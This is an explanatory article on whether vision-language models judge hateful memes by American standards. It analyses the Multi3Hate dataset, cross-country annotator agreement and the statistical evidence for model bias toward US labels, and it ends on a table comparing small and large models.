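# Cultural bias in vision-language models' judgements of harmful content

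## What does it mean for a model to judge harmful content by one country's standards?

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. Such models can be used for content moderation, where someone shows the model a meme or another post and asks whether the post is hateful. People in different countries answer that question differently, so a majority in one country may find a meme hateful while a majority in another takes it for a harmless joke. A model that gives a single verdict can match only one of these majorities. If its verdicts keep matching the same country's majority, researchers say the model has a cultural bias towards that country.

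The bias matters because no large platform can have people inspect every post. When one model moderates for many countries and its judgements don't match local opinion, it removes posts that local people find acceptable and leaves up posts they find hateful. *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection and Counterspeech Generation* (Safdari Fesaghandis and Maity, 2026) describes both errors: systems built around English miss hate in languages with little training data, and systems that first translate a post can censor marginalised speakers.

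Much of the evidence on VLMs comes from a single dataset, *Multi3Hate*. Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher (2024) produced 300 memes, each in English, German, Spanish, Hindi and Mandarin, and asked people in the United States, Germany, Mexico, India and China to judge them. The five large models they tested, all from 2024, agreed most often with the Americans.

### How a model reaches a verdict on a meme

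*From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) divides a VLM into three parts. A visual encoder turns the picture into a sequence of vectors, often by cutting it into small squares (16 by 16 pixels, say) and computing a vector for each. A language model, the kind of system behind a text chatbot, processes the instructions and writes the answer. A connecting mechanism lets the language model use the image vectors as it writes. A meme's caption is part of the picture, so the model has to read it from the pixels unless the researcher also types it into the prompt. These two input formats are called image-only and image-plus-caption.

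Bui and colleagues obtained their verdicts zero-shot, giving the model instructions but no labelled examples or training for the task. Each prompt contained a definition of hate speech, a question, the meme and two options, "a" for hate and "b" for non-hate. The researchers worded the question in three ways and ran each version with the options in both orders, so that they would not mistake a tendency to answer "a" for a judgement. They averaged the results over the six prompts. A small program extracted the verdict from each answer and accepted replies such as "non-hate" in place of a letter. Nonsensical replies counted as wrong. The prompt and the meme need not be in the same language, so a researcher can ask about a Hindi caption in English or in Hindi.

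Memes are hard to judge because a harmless image and a harmless caption can be hateful together. *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (Kiela, Firooz and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with the sentence "love the way you smell today" over a picture of a skunk. If roses replace the skunk, the sentence is no longer an insult. The dataset includes such harmless variants so that a model using only the text or only the image would fail. Trained annotators reached 84.7% accuracy, and the best model of 2020 just under 70%. Current models perform much better, but they still need both the image and the caption. On the English memes in Multi3Hate, GPT-4o matched the American verdict 75.8% of the time when it saw the image and 65.4% when it got only the caption.

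An accuracy of 84.7% only makes sense if every meme has one correct label. Kiela and colleagues ensured this by having experts settle serious disagreements over labels and by dropping memes on which even the experts differed. Their source memes came from public social media groups in the United States. The cross-cultural studies do not assume that there is a single correct label.

### What counts as hate speech

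Bui and colleagues gave their annotators and models the United Nations' working definition of hate speech. The United Nations' *Understanding hate speech* defines it as any communication in speech, writing or behaviour that "attacks or uses pejorative or discriminatory language" about a person or group "on the basis of who they are", meaning their religion, ethnicity, nationality, race, colour, descent, gender "or other identity factor". Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023) gave their annotators the same definition for *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*. People in five English-speaking countries judged the English text posts in their dataset, CREHate.

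Readers have to interpret several of these words for themselves. The UN defines "pejorative" as prejudiced, contemptuous or demeaning, but people disagree about whether a joke demeans its target or merely teases. "Other identity factor" is open-ended. The UN mentions disability, health status, sexual orientation and social origin "among many others", which leaves it unclear whether an occupation counts. Multi3Hate includes memes about the police, and one person the researchers asked about a different meme objected that job interviewers are not a protected minority.

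The phrase "on the basis of who they are" raises a different problem, because a meme about a government can easily be taken as one about its people, and a meme about a doctrine as one about believers. The UN says its definition excludes remarks about states, public officials, religious leaders or tenets of faith. The English prompt that Bui and colleagues used contains the definition but none of these exclusions.

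The UN notes that international human rights law has no universal definition of hate speech, and Safdari Fesaghandis and Maity point out that American free-speech law protects hate speech that other countries restrict. Researchers also use different definitions. Kiela and colleagues used a stricter one, close to a platform's rules. It names caste and immigration status, counts dehumanising speech and calls for exclusion, for example, as attacks, and exempts attacks on terrorist groups. A model's scores on their memes and on Multi3Hate therefore measure somewhat different things.

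### From five votes to a country label

In both cross-cultural datasets, at least five annotators from each country voted on each item, and the majority vote became that country's label. If the vote on a Multi3Hate meme was tied, Bui and colleagues collected more votes until there was a majority.

The label records the majority vote but not its margin, so a meme is labelled "hate" whether the vote was five to none or three to two. Two countries' labels can therefore differ because their publics see the meme in opposite ways, or because one annotator out of five happened to vote differently.

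How often the second thing happens depends on label reliability, that is, on how consistently annotators within one country agree. The usual measure is Krippendorff's alpha. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance).

An alpha of 1 means that annotators never disagree, and an alpha of 0 means that they agree no more often than they would by chance. Suppose half of all votes in a country are "hate". Two votes drawn at random would then differ about 50% of the time. If two annotators looking at the same meme differ 30% of the time, alpha is 1 − 0.30/0.50, or 0.4.

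Annotator agreement within each country in Multi3Hate is close to that figure, ranging from 0.39 for Mexico to 0.47 for the United States. Content analysts commonly ask for 0.8 and distrust anything below about 0.67. Bui and colleagues say their values equal or exceed those of earlier hate-speech studies. That is a fair defence of their annotators, but the labels are still noisy.

### One set of answers, two accuracies

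In an invented example, one model and annotators from two countries judge the same ten memes. Country A's annotators flag five as hate and country B's flag six, for flag rates of 50% and 60%.

| Meme | Country A | Country B | Model | Disputed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | hate | hate | hate | no |
| 2 | hate | hate | hate | no |
| 3 | hate | hate | hate | no |
| 4 | hate | hate | not hate | no |
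| 5 | hate | not hate | hate | yes |
| 6 | not hate | hate | not hate | yes |
| 7 | not hate | hate | not hate | yes |
| 8 | not hate | not hate | hate | no |
| 9 | not hate | not hate | not hate | no |
| 10 | not hate | not hate | not hate | no |

Accuracy is the share of memes on which the model's answer matches the label. The model's ten answers match country A's labels on eight memes (80% accuracy) and country B's labels on five (50%).

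Accuracy combines two kinds of error. The false positive rate is the share of harmless memes that the model flags, and the false negative rate is the share of hateful memes that it misses. Each country's labels determine which memes count as harmless or hateful. The model flags one of five harmless memes and misses one of five hateful ones under A's labels, so both rates are 20%. It flags two of four and misses three of six under B's labels, so both rates are 50%. Users in country B would see more wrongful removals and more missed hate than users in country A, even though the model treats posts from both countries the same way.

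The difference in accuracy comes entirely from memes 5, 6 and 7, the disputed memes, which the two countries label differently. The model's mistakes on memes 4 and 8 lower both accuracies equally. Without them, the accuracies would be 100% and 70%, still 30 points apart. On a disputed meme, a hate-or-not-hate answer always matches exactly one country's label. The gap is therefore the number of disputed memes on which the model's answer matches A's label, minus the number on which it matches B's, divided by the total number of memes. Here that is (3 − 0)/10, or 30 points. If the model's answer had matched B's label on meme 7, the gap would have been 10 points.

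The gap between a model's accuracy against two countries' labels also cannot exceed the share of memes on which those labels differ. In Multi3Hate, American and Indian labels differ on about a third of the memes, so a model's accuracy against US labels can exceed its accuracy against Indian labels by at most about 33 percentage points. A gap of 10 points is about 30% of that maximum.

Even so, we can't tell from a gap how the model arrived at its answers. A program that labelled all ten memes "not hate" regardless of their content would score 50% against country A and 40% against country B, because A flags fewer memes.

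### Reading, knowledge and norms

A model can miss a country's label for three quite different reasons, and only one of them amounts to judging by another country's standards.

A model may fail to read the language in a meme. If it cannot make out a Hindi caption in the image, or misunderstands what the caption means, it is judging different content from what the annotators saw. Typing the caption into the prompt helps with the first problem but not the second.

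A model may also read all the words in a meme but lack the background knowledge to understand them. One meme in Multi3Hate has the caption "just in time for new year in cologne". The German annotators were the only group in which a majority called it hate speech. On New Year's Eve 2015, Cologne recorded about 1,200 criminal complaints, nearly half of them for sexual offences, and a bitter argument over refugee policy followed. A model that doesn't connect the city with those events will probably label the meme as not hateful, which matches the American label. The American annotators may have missed the allusion too. In that case, the model and the annotators agree because both lack the same knowledge, and no American norm is involved.

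In the third case, the model understands the meme but applies another culture's norms. Bui and colleagues asked seven bilingual people with ties to both India and the United States to explain memes on which the two countries' labels differed. An annotator wrote that one meme insults the father because in India he is the patriarch and may discipline his children, whereas Americans expect parents to follow society's code of conduct towards children. Someone who knows both views of fathers must still decide which one to judge the meme by. A model that knows both and consistently applies the American view is judging by American standards.

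Better text recognition or translation deals with a reading failure, and a sentence of background may supply a missing fact. Neither resolves a difference in norms, so someone has to choose whose standards the model should apply.

### Country as a stand-in for culture

These studies compare countries, and calling that a comparison of cultures is an interpretation. Researchers who study language and culture nearly always use a stand-in for culture. Of the papers surveyed in *CultureMINE* (2026), 72.8% use language as their main stand-in and 22.2% use a country or region.

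For hate speech, country is a better unit than language. CREHate's annotators read the same posts in English, yet their five countries agreed unanimously on only 56.2% of them. A study with one label per language would have missed these disagreements. Grouping by country also makes sense because schools, media and political institutions mostly operate within national borders, moderation rules often follow national law, and researchers can check an annotator's nationality far more easily than her culture.

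One objection to judging content by a country's standards is that people within a country differ so much. Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016), in *Does Country Equate with Culture?*, pooled 558 studies of cultural values and found that about 80% of the variation was within countries. They suggest that it may make more sense to speak of the cultures of professions or social classes. Their data come from questionnaires built on a framework of work-related values, so the 80% figure does not carry over to judgements of memes, but differences within countries are still a concern there. *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (2025) criticises tests of language models for using national groups that obscure ethnic, linguistic and religious differences. Bui and colleagues acknowledge this problem for India, which has thousands of ethnic and tribal groups.

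Some of the apparent difference between India and the United States in Multi3Hate may come from the annotators' age and education rather than their country. Multi3Hate recruited annotators through Prolific, an online platform for paid study participants, and accepted only native speakers who shared the target country's nationality, had spent most of their lives there and identified only with its culture. About 94% of the Indian annotators held at least a bachelor's degree, compared with 54% of the Americans, and about 70% were under thirty, compared with 30% of the Americans. Lee and colleagues found that hate labels in CREHate differed significantly with annotators' education as well as their country.

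## Do people in different countries judge the same memes differently?

People in different countries do judge the same memes differently, but much of the disagreement arises because each label is based on only a few votes. In Multi3Hate, the labels from two countries match on 74% of the memes on average. When Bui and colleagues compared groups that mixed people from all five countries, the groups' labels matched on only 79%.

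### How Bui and colleagues built the dataset

Bui and colleagues showed people in different countries the same memes, so that differences in their judgements couldn't be due to having seen different memes. They chose 45 templates, the stock pictures that internet users reuse with new captions, and took the captions from a single English-language meme site. They machine-translated the captions, and native speakers corrected the translations. The dataset has 300 memes on 15 topics, each in five languages, for a total of 1,500 images.

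Translating the memes keeps the picture and the joke constant across countries, but not the wording. A pun may disappear in Hindi, or a German word may be harsher than the English one it replaces, and a native speaker can't always fix this. The jokes also come from the English-speaking internet, which may favour the American annotators' labels.

The votes came from 445 people, about 89 per country. Each meme received at least five votes per country, for a total of at least 7,500. That is about 17 votes per person, so the typical annotator saw only a small part of the dataset.

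### How often the labels match

A majority of American annotators flagged 51% of the memes as hateful, the lowest share of the five countries, followed by majorities of Mexican (55%), German (59%), Indian (60%) and Chinese annotators (63%). The low American figure fits a Pew Research Center survey in which 67% of Americans said people should be able to say things in public that are offensive to minorities, one of the highest shares in the survey. In most of the other countries, majorities wanted the government to be able to prevent such speech. But Pew asked whether such speech should be allowed, and someone can find a meme hateful and still oppose banning it.

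The gap between two countries' flag rates is a poor guide to how often they disagree on particular memes. Germany's flag rate is 8 points above the American rate and India's is 9 points above it, yet American labels match German labels on 78% of the memes and Indian labels on only 67%, the lowest figure for any pair. Much of that 67% could be chance, since labelling memes as "hate" at random, 51% of them for the United States and 60% for India, would still produce matching labels on half of the memes.

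All five countries agree on 44% of the memes, and pairs of countries agree on 74% on average. These two figures are enough to work out roughly how the countries divide on the rest. When one country disagrees with the other four, four of the ten country pairs disagree. When the countries split three to two, six pairs disagree. For pairs to disagree 26% of the time overall, about 38% of the memes must have a single dissenting country and about 18% a three-to-two split. Most disagreements are therefore between one country and the other four, as with the Cologne meme that only German annotators found hateful. The same arithmetic works for CREHate, where Lee and colleagues counted the posts directly and found one dissenting country on 25.5% of them.

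Agreement also varies by topic, but the 300 memes are split across 15 topics, or about 20 per topic. If two countries agreed on 14 of the 19 LGBTQ+ memes, their agreement would be 74%, with a margin of error of about 20 points either way. These results can help researchers choose topics for a larger study, but they can't establish that two countries differ more about sexuality than about religion.

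### How much of the disagreement comes from country?

Two groups of five people will sometimes reach different majorities even if they come from the same country. To find out how much of the disagreement between countries is due to chance, Bui and colleagues used a test that Lee and colleagues had applied to CREHate. For each item, the researchers pool the votes from all five countries, draw two groups of five votes at random and check whether the two majorities match. Doing this for every item gives one agreement figure for the whole dataset. Lee and colleagues repeated the procedure 100,000 times to see how much the figure varies by chance. If nationality made no difference, two countries would agree about as often as two random groups.

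In Multi3Hate, the random groups agree on 79% of the memes on average, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points. Pairs of countries agree on 74% on average, about 2.6 standard deviations lower, and agreement between the United States and India is more than six standard deviations below the random average. Agreement between the United States and Germany is only half a standard deviation below it, so Americans and Germans disagree barely more than two random groups do. Differences in translation can't fully explain the lower agreement between countries, because in CREHate, where everyone read the same English posts, it was still 2.58 standard deviations below that of random groups on average.

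By this measure, mixed groups disagree on 21% of the memes. Grouping people by country raises disagreement by about 5 percentage points on average, and by 12 points for the United States and India.

Comparing countries with randomly mixed groups is a suitable way to test whether nationality matters at all, because if it didn't, votes from different countries would be interchangeable. It is less suitable for measuring how much nationality matters. The mixed groups' 21% disagreement already includes some disagreement between countries, so subtracting it makes the effect of country look too small. Suppose, for example, that every Indian finds a meme hateful and no American does. Two groups of Indians would always agree about it, but two groups drawn from a large pool with equal numbers of Indians and Americans would disagree about half the time.

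A better comparison would be with a second panel of five people from the same country. Multi3Hate has no second panels, but the reliability of its labels allows a rough estimate of how often two such panels would agree. Suppose that each meme has its own probability of getting a "hate" vote from an annotator in a given country, and that these probabilities follow a beta distribution, a standard curve for quantities between 0 and 1. The alphas of 0.39 to 0.47 within countries then imply that two panels from one country would give the same label to roughly 80 to 85% of the memes. On that estimate, differences between countries add 6 to 11 percentage points of disagreement on average, and 13 to 18 points between the United States and India.

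With enough votes, researchers can measure this directly. In *GRASP*, Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) divide the agreement among members of a group by their agreement with everyone outside it. A ratio of 1 means that group membership makes no difference, and a ratio above 1 means that members agree more with one another than with outsiders. To test whether a ratio could be due to chance, they repeatedly shuffle the annotators' demographic profiles, keeping each person's votes together, and recalculate the ratio.

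A strict annotator raises the flag rate on every meme she sees, so it matters that each annotator's votes are kept together. The random-group test draws votes separately for each meme, as if one person's votes were unrelated, so the real variation between random groups is probably somewhat larger than 1.9 points. The difference between American and Indian annotators is large enough to remain clear after correcting for this, but the difference between American and German annotators was unclear even without the correction.

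Neither method can separate nationality from the other differences between the national samples. The Indian annotators were younger and better educated than the American ones, and they read the captions in Hindi.

### What Americans and Indians disagree about

American and Indian labels differ on 99 of the 300 memes (33%), and Indian majorities flagged 27 more memes as hateful than American majorities did. So about 63 memes are hateful only by the Indian label and about 36 only by the American one, though these counts could be off by a few because the published percentages are rounded. A lower threshold among Indians for calling something hateful would not by itself explain the memes that only the American majority flagged.

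| | Indian label: hate | Indian label: not hate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **US label: hate** | 117 | 36 | 153 |
| **US label: not hate** | 63 | 84 | 147 |
| **Total** | 180 | 120 | 300 |

Americans found 36 memes hateful that Indians did not. If Indians were only stricter, and the labels contained no noise, there would be no such memes, and the two groups' labels would differ on 27 memes instead of 99.

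Noise explains some of the 36 memes that only the first panel found hateful. By the rough estimate above, two panels from the same country would disagree on 45 to 60 of the 300 memes, and about half of those, 23 to 30, would be memes that only the first panel found hateful. That number would be lower if the second panel came from a stricter country. Thirty-six is therefore more than noise and strictness together would predict, though not by a huge margin.

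There is also good evidence that Indian annotators flag more memes overall. Lee and colleagues compared countries in CREHate with a McNemar test, which checks whether two sets of labels differ more often in one direction than the other. Applied here, to the split of 63 to 36, the same test gives a p-value of about 0.007. However, the test can't detect disagreements that cancel out. If the split had been 50 to 49, the result would not have been significant, even though the two countries would still have disagreed on a third of the memes.

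If a moderation system matched the American labels perfectly, making it stricter would catch some of the 63 memes that only Indians find hateful, but it would still remove the 36 that Indians find acceptable. No single threshold would fix both errors, because the disagreements run in both directions.

Bui and colleagues asked the seven people with ties to both countries why the labels differ. Of the reasons they gave, 84.6% involved cultural themes, 10.3% ambiguity in the meme, and 5.2% a language error. The small share of language errors suggests that poor translation of the Hindi captions is not the main reason for the lowest agreement in the dataset.

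The 84.6% is harder to interpret. If two panels from one country would disagree on 45 to 60 memes, chance could have played a part in about half of the 99 disputed ones. Yet the annotators attributed almost none of the disagreements to anything that could be chance, except perhaps those they put down to ambiguity. People asked why two countries disagree will probably look for a cultural reason, and those who know both countries well will usually find one. A useful check would be to give the annotators memes on which two panels from the same country had disagreed. If they found cultural themes there too, the 84.6% would be much weaker evidence of cultural differences. The study also covers only the pair of countries with the lowest agreement, so the figure can't be applied to Germany or Mexico.

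Still, the explanations are useful as hypotheses. A larger study could test, for example, whether people's views of a father's authority change their verdicts.

### Offensiveness ratings across 21 countries

*D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) is a much larger study, but it used text comments instead of memes. It recruited 4,309 people in 21 countries across eight regions to rate 4,554 English social media comments for offensiveness on a five-point scale. Each person rated 40 comments, and each comment received at least three ratings from every region. Half of the participants got a definition of "extremely offensive" that mentions profanity, rudeness and insults to an individual or a group, while the others used their own understanding of the term. Offensiveness is a broader idea than hate speech, since a comment can be extremely rude without attacking anyone for who they are.

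Agreement within regions was very low, with alphas between 0.09 and 0.14, far below those within countries in Multi3Hate. The researchers had deliberately chosen many comments on which earlier annotators disagreed, and a five-point scale leaves more room for disagreement than a yes-or-no question. Measured by the ratio from *GRASP*, North Americans agreed with one another 1.31 times as much as with people elsewhere. The ratio was 1.22 for Western Europe and 1.04 for the Indian region, which also included Singapore. It was 1.00 for the region made up of China, Japan, South Korea and Vietnam, so people there agreed with one another no more than with outsiders. That region may be too varied to treat as a single culture.

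People in different regions disagreed most about comments that mentioned a religion, gender identity or sexual orientation, even more than about comments chosen for being contentious. This is relevant to Multi3Hate because its memes are largely about such groups. The finding is based on roughly 1,800 comments, far more than the 19 memes in the LGBTQ+ category.

One of the most divisive comments complained about transgender athletes and students. Majorities in North America, Latin America, Oceania and the Arab region found it offensive, while majorities in Western Europe, the Indian region, sub-Saharan Africa and East Asia did not. Regions that usually agree, such as North America and Western Europe, disagreed on this comment. However, with as few as three ratings per region, one person can decide a region's majority on a single comment.

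*Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) found significant differences in average ratings between 25 of the 28 pairs of regions. Average scores ran from 0.80 in East Asia and Oceania to 1.19 in the Arab region. The differences remained when the researchers controlled for age, gender or socio-economic status, which suggests that they are not merely a product of who signs up for online studies. Giving people a definition reduced the differences between regions but did not remove them, so a more precise definition of hate speech may not settle disagreement over memes.

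North America and Western Europe were one of the three pairs without a significant difference, which resembles the American-German result in Multi3Hate. But similar averages can hide disagreement about individual posts. *Harmless Cursing or Hateful Comments* (2020) reports that Americans and Europeans clearly differed over what was hateful in a test of ten social media posts, and that Europeans did not always agree among themselves.

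Differences between individuals accounted for 39.5% of the variation in the ratings, compared with 2.9% for differences between countries and 0.7% for differences between regions. Salminen, Veronesi and colleagues (2018) had already reached the same conclusion in *Online Hate Interpretation Varies by Country, but More by Individual*. Moral outlook seems to explain part of the variation between individuals. Davani and colleagues gave all participants a questionnaire, and those who cared more than their compatriots about protecting others from harm also rated the comments as more offensive. A country's average level of that concern had no significant effect of its own.

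The 2.9% figure for Multi3Hate is low, but it measures only whether people in one country give higher ratings overall than people in another. It misses cases in which two countries are equally strict about different things. Americans and Indians differ by just 9 points in overall strictness, yet they disagree on 33% of the memes. Taking a majority of five votes also cancels out some individual differences, so country can matter more for labels than for single ratings.

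For *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online* (2021), Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues surveyed 1,696 internet users in eight countries. In every country, perceived severity rose exponentially from the mildest content to the worst, but people in different countries differed significantly in which kinds of content they considered worse.

Results for China differ between studies, so a flag rate shouldn't be read as a national trait. In Multi3Hate, Chinese annotators flagged more memes than those from any other country. In the 21-country study, Chinese participants gave the lowest ratings, averaging below 0.6, while Indian participants averaged above 1.2. Davani and colleagues suggest that Chinese norms of language use or the particular sample could explain the low ratings. More than two-thirds of their 176 Chinese participants were between 30 and 50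 years old, a larger share than in any other country.

Language may also matter, because the participants in that study read comments in English, whereas the Chinese annotators of Multi3Hate read captions in Mandarin, and an insult may feel milder in a foreign language. But people in Egypt and Brazil also read the comments in English and gave some of the highest ratings. The two studies differ in content, question, language and sample, so the reversal can't be traced to any one of these differences.

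## Do vision-language models agree most with US annotators?

On English memes, all five large models in Multi3Hate agreed more with the American annotators than with those from any other country. For GPT-4o, the gap between its agreement with American and Indian labels is too large to be explained by the choice of memes, but the gap between American and German labels could well be due to chance.

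Two of the models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, run only on their makers' servers. Anyone can download the other three: Qwen2-VL 72B from the Chinese company Alibaba, InternVL2 76B from Shanghai AI Laboratory, and LLaVA OneVision 73B. The number before the "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values it learns in training. Much more capable models have since replaced all five.

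In their main experiment, Bui and colleagues kept the prompts in English and varied the language of the memes. Each model judged the 300 memes in each of the five languages, once with the image alone and once with the image and a caption. This gives 50 combinations of model, meme language and input format, each with five accuracies, one per country.

### Accuracy on English memes

With English memes and only the image as input, the models matched each country's labels on the following percentages of memes:

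| Model | US | Germany | Mexico | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.8 | 72.2 | 69.2 | 68.7 | 63.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 70.9 | 69.7 | 68.6 | 66.7 | 65.0 |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 71.5 | 62.3 | 65.5 | 58.9 | 59.1 |
| LLaVA OneVision 73B | 71.2 | 69.1 | 69.3 | 66.2 | 64.3 |
| InternVL2 76B | 60.1 | 55.1 | 58.2 | 52.5 | 53.8 |

Every model agreed most with the US annotators, but the lead over the second country ranges from 1.2 points for Gemini to 6.0 for Qwen2-VL. The two models from Chinese developers, Qwen2-VL and InternVL2, agreed least with the Chinese annotators. A program that called every meme hateful would score 60% against Indian labels and 63% against Chinese ones, higher than either of these models.

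GPT-4o agreed with the American majority almost as often as the German majority did (78%). It matched Indian labels on 63.1% of the memes, slightly less often than the American majority did (67%).

Adding the caption to the prompt as text hardly changed GPT-4o's results on English memes. Its accuracy was 12.3 points higher against American labels than against Indian ones, compared with 12.7 points without the added text. LLaVA OneVision became less accurate against all five countries' labels, but its accuracy fell more against Indian labels (6.9 points) than American ones (2.8 points), so the gap between them grew from 6.9 points to 11.0. The input format can therefore change the gap considerably, even for the same model and memes. Gemini's published figures for the two formats are identical to the last decimal, probably because the same numbers were entered in the table twice.

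### How often GPT-4o matched the American label on disputed memes

Only disputed memes contribute to a US gap, so it helps to work out what a model did on those. Let d be the disagreement rate, the share of all memes on which two countries' labels differ. Let s be the share of these disputed memes on which the model's answer matches the American label. On the remaining 1 − s, it matches the other country's. The gap g is the difference between the two, as a share of all memes:

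g = d·s − d·(1 − s) = d·(2s − 1)

Solving for s gives

s = (1 + g/d) / 2.

A model that matched each country's label equally often on the disputed memes would have an s of 50%. GPT-4o's gap for India is 12.7 points and the disagreement rate is 33%, so s is about 69%. For Germany, the gap is 3.6 points and the disagreement rate is 22%, so s is about 58%.

The same figures imply that GPT-4o was about 79% accurate on memes that Americans and Indians label alike, so it was fairly good at recognising what both publics call hateful. Where the two publics differ, it matched the American label more than twice as often as the Indian one. A high s may still result from the model flagging few memes as hateful rather than from American norms.

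The formula assumes that every answer is a usable "hate" or "not hate". Nonsensical replies count as wrong against both countries' labels, so they push s towards 50% and make a model look more balanced than its usable answers are.

### Could the lead be chance?

GPT-4o matched the American label on about 68.5 of the 99 memes that Americans and Indians dispute (the fraction comes from averaging over six prompts). A sign test assumes that it was equally likely to match either label on each meme. It would then have matched the American label about 49.5 times, with a standard deviation of √99/2, or about 5. The actual count is 3.8 standard deviations higher, which would happen by chance less than once in 5,000 attempts.

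American and German annotators labelled 66 memes differently. GPT-4o matched the American label on about 38 of them, compared with the 33 expected by chance. The difference is only 1.3 standard deviations, and chance alone would produce one at least that large, in either direction, nearly one time in five.

The same calculation is possible for the other four models. In the table, z is the number of standard deviations above chance:

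| Model | Matches US label over Indian | z | Matches US label over German | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69% | 3.8 | 58% | 1.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 59% | 1.8 | 53% | 0.4 |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 69% | 3.7 | 71% | 3.4 |
| LLaVA OneVision 73B | 60% | 2.1 | 55% | 0.8 |
| InternVL2 76B | 60% | 1.9 | 61% | 1.8 |

Every share is above half, but most are too close to half to be conclusive. Researchers usually treat a z of about 2 as significant. With ten comparisons, one or two may pass that threshold by chance, so a standard correction raises it to about 2.8. By that standard, GPT-4o still agreed significantly more with US annotators than with Indian ones, and Qwen2-VL agreed significantly more with US annotators than with Indian or German ones. The best evidence that a model agreed with Americans more than with Germans therefore comes from Qwen2-VL, not GPT-4o.

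*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends a closely related method for comparing two models, which is to compute the standard error of the average difference between their scores on each question. This works equally well for one model scored against two sets of labels. It gives GPT-4o's 12.7-point gap for India a 95% confidence interval of about 6 to 19 points, so there is clearly a gap, but its size is uncertain. For Germany, the interval is about −2 to 9 points.

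Both methods treat the 300 memes as unrelated, although the memes share 45 templates. Related questions provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones, and Miller shows how to widen the standard error to account for this. On MGSM, a maths test that repeats each question in several languages, this correction made the standard error 1.88 times as large. With a correction of that size, GPT-4o's agreement with US annotators would still be significantly higher than its agreement with Indian annotators, but only just. The right correction here is likely to be smaller, because memes with the same picture but different jokes are probably less alike than translations of one maths problem.

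Settling the German case would require more memes. If GPT-4o's true share is 58%, a study would need roughly 1,300 memes to have an 80% chance of detecting it, more than four times as many as Multi3Hate has.

### What the published significance test measures

Bui and colleagues report some significant leads over Germany that the sign test does not confirm, because their test measures something different. They had six accuracies for each country, one per prompt. They compared pairs of countries with a Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which ranks all twelve accuracies together and checks whether one country's accuracies tend to rank higher.

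All six runs use the same memes and labels, and differ only in the wording of the question and the order of the options. A significant result therefore means that the American lead on these 300 memes would probably hold under another rewording of the prompt, but not that it would hold for other memes or other annotators.

On English memes with typed captions, for example, GPT-4o's accuracy was 75.5% against American labels and 71.7% against German ones, and neither figure varied much between prompts. This lead is significant on the rank-sum test. But among the memes that American and German annotators labelled differently, GPT-4o matched the American label on only about 11 more memes than it matched the German one, which is not significant on the sign test (z = 1.4). In the image-only format, the lead was almost as large but the accuracies varied more between prompts, and the lead is not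 significant on the rank-sum test.

The rank-sum test also gives the same p-value for a small lead as for a large one when the two sets of accuracies don't overlap. With six accuracies in each set, that p-value is about 0.002 whether the countries are 2 points apart or 20.

Testing several prompts was still worthwhile. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) points out that adding more items does not reduce the uncertainty from the choice of prompt. It cites a re-evaluation in which 31% of hypotheses tested with labels from language models led to wrong conclusions when the model or prompt varied. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes between "data noise", which comes from the choice of questions, and "prediction noise", which comes from variation in a model's answers to the same question. Prediction noise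 was typically larger than data noise in comparisons between two models.

The choice of memes adds more uncertainty to GPT-4o's gap between American and Indian labels than the choice of prompt does. The standard error is about 3.2 points from the memes and about 1.2 from variation between the six prompts. Even with both included, the gap is more than 3.5 standard errors from zero. The gap between American and German labels is about 1.2 standard errors from zero.

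### Why 42 out of 50 is weaker evidence than it looks

Across all meme languages and both input formats, American labels gave the highest accuracy in 42 of the 50 combinations. Accuracy was significantly higher with American labels than with the lowest-scoring country's labels in 39 combinations, and than with the second-highest country's labels in 18 (rank-sum test). Eight of those 18 involve GPT-4o, five Qwen2-VL and five LLaVA OneVision. Indian labels gave the lowest accuracy in 30 combinations and Chinese labels in 19.

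The eight exceptions all involve memes in languages other than English. Five are Gemini's and three are LLaVA OneVision's. The model agreed most with Mexican labels in six of them, German labels in one, Chinese labels in one and Indian labels in none. Some margins are tiny. On Mandarin memes, LLaVA OneVision scored 55.8% against Mexican labels and 55.7% against American ones. But in two of LLaVA OneVision's three exceptions, the Mexican lead over every other country was significant by the researchers' test, so the exceptions can't all be dismissed as ties.

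The 50 combinations are not independent, because they all use the same 300 memes and the same five sets of labels. If a few American majorities had gone the other way by a single vote, the accuracies in all 50 combinations would have shifted together. Treating the combinations as independent would therefore be badly misleading. Under that assumption, if no country had an advantage, each would be expected to come first in about ten combinations, and 42 would be more than 11 standard deviations above that.

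Testing the same memes in five languages adds less information than testing new memes would. In Miller's terms, the translations of one question form a single cluster, so Multi3Hate's 1,500 images include at most 300 independent memes. GPT-4o's results on English memes are nearly identical in the two input formats, which suggests that testing both formats adds even less.

The five models are also not five independent tests. LLaVA OneVision and Qwen2-VL both build on Alibaba's Qwen2 language model, and models from different companies can share tendencies too. *StereoTales* (2026) compared people's and language models' ratings of how harmful 1,580 written stereotypes were. The models rated stereotypes about gender as more harmful than people did. Some companies' models gave higher harm ratings overall, but once the ratings were adjusted for this, American, European and Chinese models differed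 from people in much the same ways. If the models in Multi3Hate also share tendencies, their agreement is weak evidence of how a new model will behave.

The 50 combinations show that the higher agreement with US annotators isn't limited to one model or input format, but they can't make up for the small number of disputed memes.

### Larger models had larger US gaps

Bui and colleagues also tested small versions of the three downloadable models, with fewer than 10 billion parameters each. On English memes in the image-only format, the average accuracies were:

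| Labels | Under 10 billion parameters | Over 70 billion parameters | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | 62.0% | 67.6% | 5.6 points |
| Mexico | 61.7% | 64.3% | 2.6 points |
| Germany | 60.1% | 62.2% | 2.1 points |
| China | 58.1% | 59.2% | 1.1 points |
| India | 58.0% | 59.1% | 1.1 points |

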